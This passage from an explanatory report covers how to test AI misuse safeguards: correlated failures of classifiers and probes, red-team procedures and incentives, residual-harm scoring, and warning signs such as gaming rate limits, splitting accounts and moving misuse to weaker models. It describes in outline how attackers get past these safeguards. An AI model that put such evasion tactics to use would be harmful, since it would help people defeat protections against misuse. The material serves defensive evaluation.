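Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, but almost seven times as many attacks get past both as the multiplication predicts. An attacker who notices this will disguise every request, and 67% will get through. The correct calculation is

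share missed by both = share missed by A × share of those that B also misses

In the example, this is 10% × 68% = 6.8%.

Safeguards that use different kinds of evidence are less likely to fail together. Cunningham and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. A probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. The errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent, though not fully.

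A rate limit should be more independent of a classifier, since disguising a request doesn't change the number of requests. But one event, such as the theft of a trusted company's key, can defeat both. The key may come with a high rate limit and relaxed classifiers, and its payment details won't link it to the attacker's other accounts.

To find out how often two safeguards fail together, testers have to run the same attacks against both and count the ones that neither stops. They also need a lot of attacks, because even if none of 300 gets past both, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

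### A test procedure

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives a step-by-step plan for such tests, and Clymer and colleagues apply it in a worked example. The procedure below draws on their example and adds checks on live traffic.

1. Write down which harm the safeguards should prevent, who might cause it, and how much money, time and how many accounts that person would have.
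2. Give red-teamers the same resources, and let them change tactics whenever something fails.
3. Measure how much harmful help they get, as well as how many requests the service blocks.
4. Check live traffic for activity bunched just below a limit and for misuse that has moved to weaker products.
5. Set a date on which each threshold expires unless someone renews it.

Testers should have resources similar to those of the attacker they are simulating. A test of whether a novice can get help with a weapon might allow $30,000 and several months, while a test of defences against model copying needs thousands of accounts. The provider can create these accounts itself, as long as the people who run the detection systems don't know which ones they are. Clymer and colleagues would also let testers search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a real attacker could.

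Replacing closed accounts would waste the testers' time, so Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of account bans separately. In the main test, the service tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If a tester breaks the safeguards after 40 hours and would have been banned 30 times, and a new account takes two hours to set up, the attack would take 100 hours in total. Experts have to estimate the effect of illegal shortcuts, such as buying stolen identities, because the testers can't use them.

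Testers also need a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying bonuses for breaking the safeguards, dropping contractors who do much worse than the others, and excluding people who own shares in the company, since they would benefit from a launch.

### Measuring the harm that remains

The share of harmful requests that a safeguard blocks can be misleading. Suppose safeguard A blocks 99% of 10,000 harmful requests and safeguard B blocks 95%. Graders score each answer that gets through from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). If the 100 answers that get past A all score 1, and the 500 that get past B are so garbled that they average 0.05, then A lets through more harmful help, with a total score of 100 compared with 25 for B.

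*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research should focus on how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. Measuring this requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, because some of the answers that get past the safeguards may be easy to find elsewhere.

Clymer and colleagues also estimate how many attackers the extra work would put off. If an attack needs r answers, the attacker can use Q answers a day, and evading the safeguards takes E(r) days in total, then

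time needed = r/Q + E(r)

Suppose an attack needs 60 answers at two a day, and evading the safeguards takes another 45 days. The attack then takes 75 days instead of 30. If 40 of every 100 potential attackers would work for 30 days but only 12 would work for 75, the safeguards deter 28 of them. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The model also doesn't work well for harms that need only a few answers, where one lucky jailbreak may be enough.

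### Warning signs in the data

| Failure | What it looks like | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The red team was too weak | Testers found nothing, but outsiders publish working jailbreaks soon after launch | The published jailbreaks give useless answers |
| Blocking doesn't reduce harm | Blocks increase, but the total score of harmful answers that get through stays the same | More people are attacking |
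| Safeguards fail together | Most attacks missed by one safeguard also get past the other | The sample is too small |
| People are gaming a limit | Many accounts stop just below it | Customers have set their own software to stay within the limit |
| People are splitting accounts | The number of accounts rises and use per account falls, but total use barely changes | A free trial has attracted light users |
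| Misuse has moved | Flags fall on the strongest model and rise on a weaker one | Customers switched to the weaker model because it was cheaper |
| A threshold is out of date | More ordinary users reach it every month | A temporary rush, such as exam season |

Bunching is easy to misread because a cap creates some of it. With a cap of 100 requests a day, anyone who wants to send 150 ends up with exactly 100 accepted requests and some rejected ones. Someone gaming the cap is more likely to stop at 97 every day and never get a rejection. The operator can test this by lowering the cap to 80 for a random tenth of accounts. If many of those accounts then stop at 77, they are adjusting to the limit. Honest developers do this too, so bunching is a reason to check whether the accounts are linked, but it doesn't justify banning them.

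There are too few large models for their training compute to show a clear pattern. A regulator can instead examine more closely any training run that ends between 9 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, and ask for its hardware records and benchmark results.

To measure displacement, a provider has to track the same kind of misuse across all its products. Suppose a new classifier reduces flagged hacking requests to the strongest model from 1,000 a week to 200, while those to an older model rise from 100 to 700. About three-quarters of the missing requests have then moved to the older model. That may still be an improvement if the older model is much less helpful to attackers, so graders should score its answers too. They should also score the answers when Anthropic itself reroutes a blocked request to a weaker model.

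A provider usually can't see misuse that moves to a competitor, as Zhipu's did when Zhipu gave up on Fable 5. To address this, companies would have to share what they know about attackers or let an outside body run the same tests on all their products.

### Setting a date for the next reset

Clymer and colleagues recommend continuing to test after launch and fixing the safeguards within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the acceptable level. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to pass that level after a universal jailbreak appeared. But the simulation used example numbers, and they call the one-month deadline arbitrary. A month would be much too slow for an attack like the cloud break-in that took three hours.

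Each threshold should have an expiry date, perhaps three months away, and a named person who has to renew or change it. That person should recalculate the false positive rate on recent traffic and check how many flags reviewers can handle, how many attempts a jailbreak takes and what an account costs. A new model or a working jailbreak should prompt an earlier review.

Safeguards can get weaker even if nobody changes them. If the price of a verified account falls from $30 to $10, an attacker with $30,000 can make 150,000 attempts instead of 50,000, and the chance of finding a serious vulnerability rises from 22% to 53%.
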